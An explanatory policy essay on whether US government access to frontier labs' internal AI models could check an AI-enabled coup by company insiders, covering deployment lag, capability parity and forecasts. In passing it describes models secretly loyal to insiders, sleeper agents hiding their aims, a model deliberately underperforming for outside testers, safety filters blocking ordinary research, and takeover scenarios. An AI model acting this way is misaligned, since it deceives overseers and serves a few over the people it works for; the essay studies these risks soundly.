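# Government access to AI labs' best internal models as a check on insider power grabs

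## Internal models, company insiders and the fear of an AI-enabled coup

Government access to internal AI models is a proposed safeguard against a seizure of power by the people who build advanced AI. AI companies use their newest models before selling them. Some writers on AI policy fear that a few people inside such a company could use this head start to gain political power or, in the worst case, overthrow a government. Proponents argue that officials with the same models could notice an attempt, match it, or deter it by making it look hopeless. Most of the debate concerns the United States, because most of the companies are there.

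These companies are called frontier labs, meaning that they train AI models with capabilities at or near the best in the world. A model is the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. There are few frontier labs. By April 2025, only three companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). In this debate, an insider is someone whose position in a frontier lab gives them access to models or computing power that outsiders lack. Senior executives matter most because they can grant themselves access that others have to request.

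### Why labs use models before releasing them

When a lab finishes training a model, its staff can use it, but the lab cannot yet sell it. *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes the work done in the following weeks. Engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheap enough to run for the public, and improve it on the tasks customers care about. Sometimes this takes months. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI announced the reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

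Using a model inside the lab during this period is called internal deployment, and the model is called an internal model, though the institute prefers "undisclosed model". Definitions of "internal model" vary a little. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) records that Meta's definition covers only models available to its own personnel. Other writers also count models that a few chosen outside experts can use.

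Part of the delay before release is for safety testing, which Acharya and Delaney welcome in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. They also give a commercial reason. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers is worth a great deal to the company that has it alone, and selling it gives competitors the same tool. In a September 2026 post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before general release, and wrote that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months.

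The version that staff use also differs from the one the public eventually gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) sorts the differences into three kinds: how the lab configures the model, who can access it, and what they do with it.

The main difference in configuration between internal and public models is their safeguards. Labs keep "helpful-only" models, which they train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI has described its research-only models this way. Labs may also deliberately make the public version weaker. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a version of its Mythos 5 model with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research.

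Computing power adds to the difference, because a model tends to answer a question better when it spends more computation on it. OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, when given more computation per problem. Someone who decides where the lab's chips go can therefore get better answers from the same model than a colleague can.

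The most important use of internal models is AI research itself. By Anthropic's count, which the America First Policy Institute cites, output of production code per employee in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the average from before 2025, and AI wrote more than 80% of it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. These figures come from the companies, and volume of code is a poor measure of progress. Still, they show that the labs already use internal models to build the next ones.

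### How far ahead the insiders are

The America First Policy Institute estimated that, as of early 2026, the top companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public models.

A newer estimate of the gap between internal and public models uses company data. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of the company's internal and public models by date. Brinton's forum post of 24 November, *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to calculate the gap for each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's index of general capability, or 5.4 counting the period when the company had to withdraw Fable.

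Anthropic's index is its own version of one that the research group Epoch AI maintains, so Epoch's data offers a way to convert points into months. On Epoch's index, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months, since January 2026. Eight points is also roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At about two points a month, Anthropic's insiders were some two and a half months ahead. The conversion is crude because the two indexes differ, but the result is close to the institute's figure.

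This may understate the lead that matters here, because METR's chart dates an internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Any smaller group with earlier access had a longer lead, and the fear of a coup by a few insiders is about such a group. An average also hides the longest leads. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and four months later, when *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared, the public still did not have access to it.

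The most recent account is the starkest and the least precise. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, some of which were about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. The report doesn't quantify the gap between internal and public models, and people alarmed by a model may overrate it. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that internal models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field, which is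 relevant to judging the risk of a coup.

Internal models' lead over public ones may well grow, even if the wait between internal and public use stays the same. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling is right, a two-month lead now brings as much progress as a four-month lead used to. The doubling might be wrong, because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

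The wait before a public release could also grow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that each task a release requires slows a company racing to build the next model. These tasks include adding misuse filters, dealing with cloud partners and lawyers, and training the model further so that it can make slides. Researchers also seem to expect labs to hold models back. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports clear answers on this question from twenty interviewees. Half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, and the answers are forecasts. One participant thought labs would keep the large original and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, in which case a steady stream of public releases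 would reveal little about the company's internal models.

### What an AI-enabled coup is

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group using advanced AI. The fullest treatment of the idea is an April 2025 report by Davidson and colleagues for the research organisation Forethought. They consider leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt such a coup. The AI they have in mind surpasses the top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and they write that the systems of 2025 were nowhere near that level.

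Their argument starts from the fact that rulers and plotters need the cooperation of many people. A dictator needs soldiers to turn up, officials to process orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, two senior US Justice Department officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

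A small force can carry out a coup, but only if the rest of the army stays out of it. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Plotters in mature democracies can't count on the rest of the army standing aside, because soldiers there are mostly loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to be, which largely explains why coups there are so rare. So the check on power comes less from the number of plotters a coup requires than from the much larger number of people who have to go along with it or look away.

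Advanced AI could remove that check by doing those people's jobs. In a rough calculation, Davidson and colleagues suggest that the largest AI company might command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030, while estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched people operation for operation, the company could run between one million and ten billion workers around the clock. This range is too wide to be much of a forecast, and nobody has shown that AI can match the brain's efficiency. But even the low end is about the size of a big country's army, and these workers would have no families to worry about and no commitment to the constitution unless someone had trained it into them.

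### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways an AI-enabled coup could happen. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one person or small group instead of the law or an institution. They don't expect this by default, since the public would press for AI that follows the law, particularly in the army. They still worry because leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, nobody has a good rule for what an AI should do when lawful authorities disagree, and scrutiny would weaken during a war. In one of their examples, some engineers at a lab want ethical limits on an AI that will replace senior staff, but management argues that the limits would hurt productivity, and the lab ends up with a system that carries out any instruction that isn't illegal. Mills's sources describe the strongest internal models as hard, perhaps impossible, to control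 in tests, and a would-be autocrat who can't control an AI can't rely on its loyalty. Davidson and colleagues concede that visibly misaligned systems would make a coup less likely, but they fear that a plotter could be fooled by a system that only seemed obedient.

A secret loyalty is a disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its user. Researchers have already built crude demonstrations, known as sleeper agents, that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that such deception was easy to discover and that planting it unnoticed in a prominent model would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. Automated research would make this easier, since an executive could have AI systems do the work with no human colleague watching. A compromised model could then build the same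 loyalty into its successors, one of which a government or army might eventually buy. Whether auditors with weaker AI could find the loyalty is a separate question.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI capabilities that would help them seize power. For this to happen, one lab, or a very few, must pull well ahead of the rest, and fewer people inside the leading lab must have access to its models. Rising costs and AI-driven research might create such a lead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research completely, AI will advance as much as it would in three years at recent rates. According to the America First Policy Institute, lab employees now typically get unrestricted access to the best undisclosed models, and the institute worries that thousands of them may know of a new capability before the government does.

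An invented example shows how access could shrink through the steps that Davidson and colleagues describe. A lab finishes a model that outclasses human experts at hacking, and its security team sensibly restricts it to forty people. The chief executive asks for an exemption with no monitoring, arguing that logs are a legal liability, and nobody in the company has the power to refuse. Over the next year, AI systems take over the research, so most of the forty no longer need the model and then become unnecessary to the company. The executive, who also allocates the chips, reserves a large share for personal projects. Outsiders test a version that deliberately performs below its ability. By the end, one person directs a vast, expert AI workforce, and hardly anyone else knows how capable it is.

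Almost every step in the story has a respectable reason behind it, and the executive need not have been planning anything at the start. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely cases begin with someone who wants far less power than a coup would bring. The motive could be vanity, ideology or a sincere belief that catastrophe will follow if the wrong people get there first. They don't claim that any current executive is planning a coup, or say how common such people are. They suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only when they have a clear opportunity, so their remedies, which include sharing the strongest models with several independent parties, aim largely to prevent that opportunity.

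## What capability parity means

Sharing the strongest models with the government removes the opportunity for a coup only if the government's access is good enough. A government has state capability parity when it can use AI about as capable as the best that a lab's insiders can use. Officials don't have parity if they only know about a model or hold a copy they can't run. They also lack it if they can use the same models as ordinary employees but the chief executive can use a more capable one.

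Cleo Nardo uses similar terms in *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 forum post about safety researchers and auditors who work outside the labs. Nardo uses "model access gap" for the difference between what lab employees can use and what these outsiders can use, and "model access parity" for a small gap. The same terms can describe a government's access.

### What parity is not

A briefing tells officials about a model but doesn't let them use it. The America First Policy Institute treats reporting as a separate policy option from access, in which companies would tell agencies, perhaps monthly, how their best undisclosed models score on benchmarks and how much computing power they use to run them. Briefings also go out of date. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes the company as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says such a lag would have seemed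 fine a year earlier but now seems long. The lab also may not know everything worth reporting. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of that internal model because its most concrete tests no longer picked up increases in ability.

Capability parity requires working access, meaning the ability to use a model for one's own tasks at a useful scale, and permission to test the model doesn't provide that. One researcher who replied to Nardo's post pointed out that studying a model goes better with a view of its internal workings and the ability to retrain it, while working access mostly requires ample usage and few restrictions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR a version without guardrails to evaluate, which would refuse less than the version customers get. Yet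 Nardo's understanding is that evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute can't use the best internal models to speed up their own research.

Suppose an agency tests a model and finds that it is extraordinarily good at breaking into networks. The agency then knows what insiders could do with the model, but can't use it to search the Treasury's networks for a break-in unless the lab also allows that. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the related argument that tests before release aren't enough on their own to establish what a model adds in a particular operation. It also finds no agreed meaning of "adequate" access, even for testing. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate access" but doesn't define it.

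A government can also buy the public version of a model, but that version may be deliberately weaker, as with Anthropic's Fable 5, or the lab may hold back part of it. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An agency among those testers might reach parity in hacking but would still know nothing about anything OpenAI had not yet announced.

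Owning a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may not be the strongest form of access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from access to it, which also depends on resources, usable software and whether the model suits the task. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model released in 2024, needed a dozen top-end Nvidia chips to run at its original precision on the longest inputs it could take. The chips alone cost $300,000 or more. A government could afford that many times over, but it would need a great many such installations to match a lab's whole fleet. Some code also depends on libraries that only the developer has. And the weights are a copy of one model, which the lab will soon replace with a better one.

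Control over a lab is also different from access to its best models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own employees, away from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by cutting off everyone's access to both. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and that the controls did not cover it. Officials could therefore shut down two models without being able to use a better one, and perhaps without knowing about it. RUSI notes that President Trump and other officials have also favoured government stakes in AI companies, after the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Owning shares in a lab would not in itself let the government use its models. A government that controlled a lab could demand access, but it would still have to make the demand and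 know which model to ask for.

### Five sources of the gap

Nardo's post lists five things that could open a gap between insiders and outsiders, ranked by how severe Nardo expects each to be. Apart from a tentative mention of a few testing bodies, Nardo leaves out governments, reasoning that a government has leverage over the labs that researchers lack. The list still applies to a government agency, but in a different order.

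A lab may never release its best model, or may release it only to chosen partners. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to release it. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might be holding it back because it is specialised for internal tasks, in which case an agency without it might not lose much. It might also be too dangerous to release. Anthropic's own explanation is that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. A government could still get access to a model that the public can't use, since the chosen partners could include the military. But a rule that applies only when a company plans a release would not cover Model 2.

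Deployment lag is the wait between internal use and release. Nardo expects it to grow, mainly because governments will play a larger part in release decisions and move slowly. A longer lag affects an agency differently from a researcher, because officials may be using the model while they hold up its public release. The US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get a model. If insiders are about two and a half months ahead of the public, this access would shorten that lead over the government by at most a month.

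Nardo doubted that safeguards, the refusals and filters on public models, would contribute much to the gap, partly because insiders may face them too. Several people who replied to the post disagreed. One said that safeguards against hacking had been a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another, at Forethought, said that Fable had often blocked ordinary strategy research during about five days of use. An investigator would probably hit these filters more often than a researcher does, since looking for a cyberattack or a hidden weapons project means asking about cyberattacks and weapons. Labs run programmes that loosen the hacking filters for approved organisations, but one participant knew of no equivalent for AI research, which an official would need to understand if a lab's insiders were pulling ahead.

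Cost and rate limits affect a government differently from outside researchers. Nardo thinks those researchers could afford the best models if labs sold them without a markup, and a government has far more money. But a government may still not get as much use of the model as it needs, because the lab's research teams want the same chips. The people who allocate those chips may be the ones the government is worried about.

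The last source is elicitation, the techniques that get the best performance out of a model. These include fine-tuning (further training on chosen tasks) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long jobs). Nardo expects little trouble here, because the labs will have tuned their internal models for coding and research, and much of that skill should carry over to outsiders' work. It may carry over less well to the work of an agency that traces hidden payments or looks for spies. Nardo suggests that outsiders with unusual work write benchmarks for the labs to train towards. That's awkward for a government, because a good benchmark for catching a lab's executives would show those executives what the government looks for.

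I'd put elicitation higher for an agency than Nardo does for researchers, and cost lower.

### What a delay costs

Nardo's argument about lag uses numbers from the AI Futures Model, a tool that a research group called the AI Futures Project built to forecast AI development. Each number is a speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI software research goes with AI than without it. The table's "cost" columns divide the insiders' speed-up by that of someone whose best model is three or six months old.

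| Date | Insiders | Three months behind | Cost | Six months behind | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | 2x | 1.4 | 1.5x | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 9.3 | 3.3x | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 20 | 9x | 189 |

In February 2029, for example, insiders do as much research in one month as would take seven years unaided. In that month, someone whose model is three months old does nine months' worth, and someone whose model is six months old does a little over three months' worth. By May, insiders do more than 140 years' worth in a month.

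The same delay puts outsiders behind by different factors in different rows of the table. If U(t) is the insiders' speed-up at time t, an outsider with a delay of d has a speed-up of U(t − d), and so is behind by a factor of U(t) / U(t − d). If the speed-up doubled every six months forever, the factor for a three-month delay would always be 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, however advanced the models became. For the factor to keep growing, the doublings have to come faster and faster, which is what Nardo means by superexponential progress. In the table, a factor of 1.4 for a three-month delay corresponds to a doubling about every six months, a factor of 9.3 to one about every four weeks, and a factor of 20 to one about every three weeks. The factors for successive delays multiply, so the factor for a six-month delay in May 2029 is the three-month factor for May times the three-month factor for February,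 or 20 times 9.3, which is roughly 189.

These figures are all fragile forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) warns readers not to trust the model completely, and notes that only some of its inputs rest on data while the rest are intuitive guesses. The dates are for the arrival of three hypothetical AI systems. The first is good enough that a lab would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The second matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the third is far beyond them. June 2028 fits the forecast for the first system that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, gave in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast was two years later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single input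 can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The speed of progress matters more here than its starting date, and it is just as uncertain. In a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project, Lifland explained that replacing one of Kokotajlo's inputs with his own lengthens the time from the first milestone to the third from 1 year to 1.75 years. If that slowdown were spread evenly, a three-month delay in the final stage would mean falling behind by a factor of about 6 instead of 20.

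Nardo also thinks the table overstates the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research. This is even more true of a government. Some of its work, such as defending networks, is close to software, but AI won't make other steps, such as getting a judge to sign a warrant, 84 times faster.

For now, delay matters little for research speed. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By that estimate, even researchers with no AI would have worked at more than half Anthropic's speed. But research speed isn't the only thing that matters. RUSI observes that models' offensive hacking ability has risen steeply with each generation, and an agency one generation behind might have a model that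 can't do a particular job at any speed.

### Hard cases

An agency with the best model but very little computing power has parity with the lab only on small jobs. Each of its copies is as good as the lab's, but the agency might run a thousand while the lab runs a million. It can probably find out what the model can do, and it might use the model on one urgent problem. It can't search every government network at once, or check the work of a million copies with a thousand. It also can't spend as much computation as the lab on a single hard question, and more computation can change the answer, as it did with OpenAI's o1.

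*An agency has last month's checkpoint*, a version of the model saved during its development. In late 2026 that would be close enough for most purposes. If growth is steady within each quarter, the forecast in the table implies that an agency one month behind would have about 89% of the insiders' speed-up in mid-2028, less than half by February 2029, and not much more than a third by May. So a rule that allowed a 30-day delay could deliver parity when officials wrote it and fail to deliver it a few years later, even if everyone followed it.

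*An agency has a helpful-only version, but the chief executive alone has something better.* This might be a newer model, or the same one with further training on the executive's own projects. The agency then has a model as capable as the one nearly everyone in the company uses, including its security team, but it doesn't have parity. The researcher who separated studying from using also thought it plausible that a leading lab would restrict its best model to an ever narrower group of staff, possibly in a secret unit. The America First Policy Institute's proposed trigger for disclosure would in principle cover this, since it applies to any system at or above the company's own state of the art, whatever its stage of development. But the trigger relies at first on tests of hacking ability, which someone would have to run on the executive's private version.

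*The agency and the insiders may have equal models but unequal skill.* RUSI argues that scaffolding, tooling and the operator's skill are crucial to what a model can do. Its example is a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model with custom scaffolding. If insiders do better because they have tools or fine-tuned versions that the lab hasn't shared, the government's AI is less capable and there is an access gap. If officials have all of that and use it badly, they have parity but are wasting it. This distinction will blur as models need less steering, because more of the skill will be in the model and its software.

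Each of these agencies has only part of what the labs have, so it makes little sense to ask whether a government has parity without specifying the tasks, the size of the gap, and whom the government is compared with. Suppose that in February 2029 an agency gets each model on the same day as most of the lab's staff, but the chief executive gets it a month earlier. The agency has no gap with most of the staff, but the forecast gives the executive about twice the agency's research speed-up. The executive is the right comparison because the fear is of a power grab by a few people at the top of a company.

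The estimate of two and a half months for Anthropic's lead counts from the wrong date, the day most employees could use a model.

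## The argument in the AI-enabled coup literature, premise by premise

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the forecasting model behind Nardo's table, made an early case for wider access in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). The paper uses AGI to mean AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that frontier capabilities at the time existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them, and predicted that a lab with AGI would try to keep it secret for longer. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and the government shutting them down. Fewer people would also need to know, because AI would do much of the research.

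Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely get this wrong and end up with AI that pursued the wrong goals. If they got it right, they could have the AI help them take over the US government. They might not set out to do that. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear they would be put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up control, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

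White House involvement makes things worse in this scenario. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it. But if the lab's leaders had already told the President about it and pleaded for help keeping it from China, the President would see the whistleblower as a traitor. So even leaders with bad motives would want to bring the President in. Congress might not be told. The Manhattan Project's leaders failed to hide the atomic bomb from Stalin, but they did hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding.

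Kokotajlo's remedy is for labs to publish the scores of their best internal models and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in use inside the company. Labs would keep the weights secret. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but came to believe that even they would be tempted to abuse so much power.

One reader replied that sharing the news doesn't give more people power, because the power lies with whoever chooses the AI's goals. In this view, telling the President would only move power from the company to the President. This objection is weaker against Kokotajlo's plan, which gives thousands of outsiders a chance to study the models, than against a plan that gives only the government access.

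### Who should have which capabilities

Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the capabilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still struggle to take over a country because "different actors could keep each other in check". They offer little argument for this claim, which assumes that AI doesn't make attack much easier than defence. If it did, equal capabilities would just give everyone a chance to strike first.

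Davidson and colleagues expect access to concentrate within labs, through the security rules and automation described earlier, and also between labs. The cost of developing a frontier model was rising about 2.5 times a year, and a lab with a big lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals or sabotaging their training runs. But more than twenty groups have trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups can often copy a frontier capability within a year or two. Davidson and colleagues judge these counterarguments weaker, and a year or two would be a long delay if AI starts to improve itself.

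Sharing has a cost, because every extra holder of a dangerous capability is another who might misuse or leak it. Davidson and colleagues strongly advise against letting one person or group be the only holder. Letting nobody have a capability is safe only if nobody can get round the guardrails, since the first to do so would have it alone. Their proposed rules therefore vary with the capability:

| Capability | Who should have it | Main conditions |
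|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few holders, with several government bodies overseeing them | Both the executive and the legislature take part, and no one person commands too many autonomous weapons |
| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems first, especially in labs and the military, then others | Several people monitor the defenders, so that nobody exploits a weakness instead of fixing it |
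| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and government testing institutes | No small group has much better models or much more computing power than the rest |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible, and otherwise lab staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | If a capability stays restricted, several trusted parties can at least see how its holders use it |

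The rule for hacking goes further than parity. The first defenders inside a lab shouldn't include its executives or the staff who do the last stages of training, because those people are best placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model. A security team would therefore temporarily have access that the chief executive didn't.

The rule for strategy comes closest to parity as the previous section defined it. Trusted parties, who could include journalists and academics, would get the same level of access as the lab's executives and the head of state. Davidson and colleagues would make an exception for AI so persuasive that giving it to everyone would be destabilising.

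Davidson and colleagues include government officials in their proposal, but always alongside other people, and they give the legislature and opposition parties as much weight as the executive. They count heads of state among the most likely coup plotters, so they would probably not want the executive branch to be the only outside body with access to the labs' models. State capability parity is therefore a much narrower proposal than theirs.

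Competition between labs could provide some of the same protection. In an August 2025 interview, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson said having just two separate labs would bring many of the benefits of competition. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and one lab's AI could control a military robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. He thought several regulated labs would be safer than a single national project, but that existing safeguards were so poor that a carefully designed national project might still improve on them.

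### The argument in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model made the question of who should have access more immediate. The company considered the model too dangerous for public release and gave it to its own staff, a small set of customers and then the partners in Project Glasswing, who included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. This roughly followed the rule of giving defenders access first, since the partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

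A forum post on coup risk soon afterwards supported Glasswing but raised the concern that one private company was deciding who deserved protection, with no agreed criteria. A model this good at hacking also lets a plot cause disruption at the right moment with fewer people. The post predicted that governments would come to see access as a matter of sovereignty and that plotters would try to pressure or infiltrate whoever controlled it. It proposed public rules for access, which a government could write without having parity itself.

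The America First Policy Institute comes closer to defending parity. Its mid-2026 paper concludes that the government needs "visibility, and probably access" to the best models. One option is for the President to require top companies to submit a new model to agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury as soon as it matches or beats the company's best. That would give the government nearly equal timing, though the agencies would still need the means to use the model. But the institute's reasons are foreign theft, untrustworthy employees and the defence of American networks. The insider it worries about is a researcher working for China, and it doesn't discuss a chief executive trying to seize power.

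*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also covers employees who might steal, misuse or alter internal models. It proposes that labs send regulators confidential evidence of their defences, which would give officials information but not access to the models. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo thought it might be good for the government to have the best internal models, but worried about it having much better access than the public.

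Other writers want the state to have far more than parity. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading labs would merge and the US government would be "at the helm". Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his reason for not being alarmed by this: "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". Such a merger would leave only one body with the strongest AI, so the labs and the state could no longer watch each other as they could under parity.

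Forethought, which published the report by Davidson and colleagues, has also written about the danger from governments. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, whereas AI loyal to one leader might not refuse. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive branch at the expense of the other branches.

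None of these writers defends state parity as a remedy for a coup by lab insiders. Those who fear insiders want many parties to have the models, while those who most want the state to have them are worried about other threats. The argument for state parity as a check on insiders has to combine points from both groups.

### Seven premises

1. The danger comes from insiders having much stronger AI than everyone else. This is false if other people's AI is nearly as good, or if plotters can succeed without a lead.
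2. The government learns of the best model and gets it in time. This is false if the lab hides the model, as it may be able to do while *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that governments generally can't see into internal use, or if a better model replaces it before officials get access.
3. The government can put the model to work. This is false if officials lack the computing power, skilled staff, data or legal permission to use it.
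4. The model serves the government as faithfully as it serves insiders. This is false if it secretly works for someone at the lab, in which case it might deliberately do worse work for officials or give them bad advice.
5. Equal capability favours the state, or at least does not favour the attacker. This is false if hiding a plot is easier than finding it, or if one successful surprise attack is enough.
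6. Officials would act, and insiders know it. This is false if officials would hesitate or quarrel over the evidence, or if insiders expect them to.
7. The state is not itself the usurper or the insiders' partner. This is false if a president uses the models to stay in power, or joins the lab's leaders as Kokotajlo feared.

Detection, matching and deterrence rely on these premises to different degrees.

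| Premise | Detecting an attempt | Matching insiders | Deterring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The danger comes from a lead | Partly, because some plots need no lead but leave traces | Yes | Yes, if the threat is that officials can match them |
| 2. Timely access | Yes, though a short delay may be tolerable | Yes, and delay costs most here | Insiders must believe it |
| 3. Ability to use the model | Yes, at modest scale | Yes, at something like the lab's scale | Insiders must believe it |
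| 4. A faithful model | Yes | Yes | Insiders must believe it |
| 5. No advantage to the attacker | Finding a plot must be feasible | Yes | Insiders must believe it |
| 6. Willingness to act | Officials must act on what they find | Officials must act | Officials must seem willing, and insiders must know it |
| 7. A trustworthy state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deterrence depends on what the insiders believe. Even good access would deter nobody if the government kept it entirely secret. Bluffing about access might work for a while, but the insiders would know which models their company had handed over.

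Matching is the most demanding. If each premise had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all seven hold would be a little under half. At 80% each, it would be about one in five. This calculation understates the argument's strength, since most of the premises can be partly true, as when an agency has only enough chips for small jobs. But someone who finds every premise fairly plausible can still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

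### Do plotters need a lead?

The first premise combines a prediction that insiders will be far ahead with a claim that their lead is what would make a coup possible.

Insiders' lead over the public was modest for most of 2026, at two or two and a half months by the estimates in the first section. Hacking matters in many coup scenarios, and according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), two security evaluations found that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. Outside evaluators can only compare the models they can get, so these results don't rule out a much stronger model inside a lab, and Mills's sources in November described internal models far beyond the public ones. But the results do suggest that a lead in hacking may not last long.

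The prediction therefore depends on AI research speeding up. In a scenario that Davidson gives a 40% chance, a four-month lead would separate models as different as GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart. That is a serious probability, but it leaves a 60% chance of slower progress in those months. The lab would also need a lead over other labs, not just over the public. If two or three labs were level, the government might use one lab's best model to monitor another, provided the rival would share it. Access to a particular lab's models matters most when no other lab has anything as good.

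Whether a plotter needs a lead depends on the kind of plot. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and two of them rely heavily on a lead. To hack an army's robots, plotters would have to find weaknesses in many systems at once that the army's defenders had missed. To build a secret arsenal, they would need to be far better than anyone else at designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues think that a single lab's AI could do more thinking about military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A government with the same AI and enough computing power might find the weaknesses first or develop a defence against the weapons.

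A plot can also exploit a bad chain of command, which doesn't require a lead in AI. Suppose a president insists, during a confrontation with China, that military robots obey only the commander-in-chief. The president would control the robots even if everyone had equally good AI. Filan asked, in effect, why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a usurper. Davidson replied that the advantage in this case comes from deciding whom the robots obey, and opponents can't install their own software on hardware the government controls. Giving the government better models wouldn't help, because it already has the robots and its leader is the plotter.

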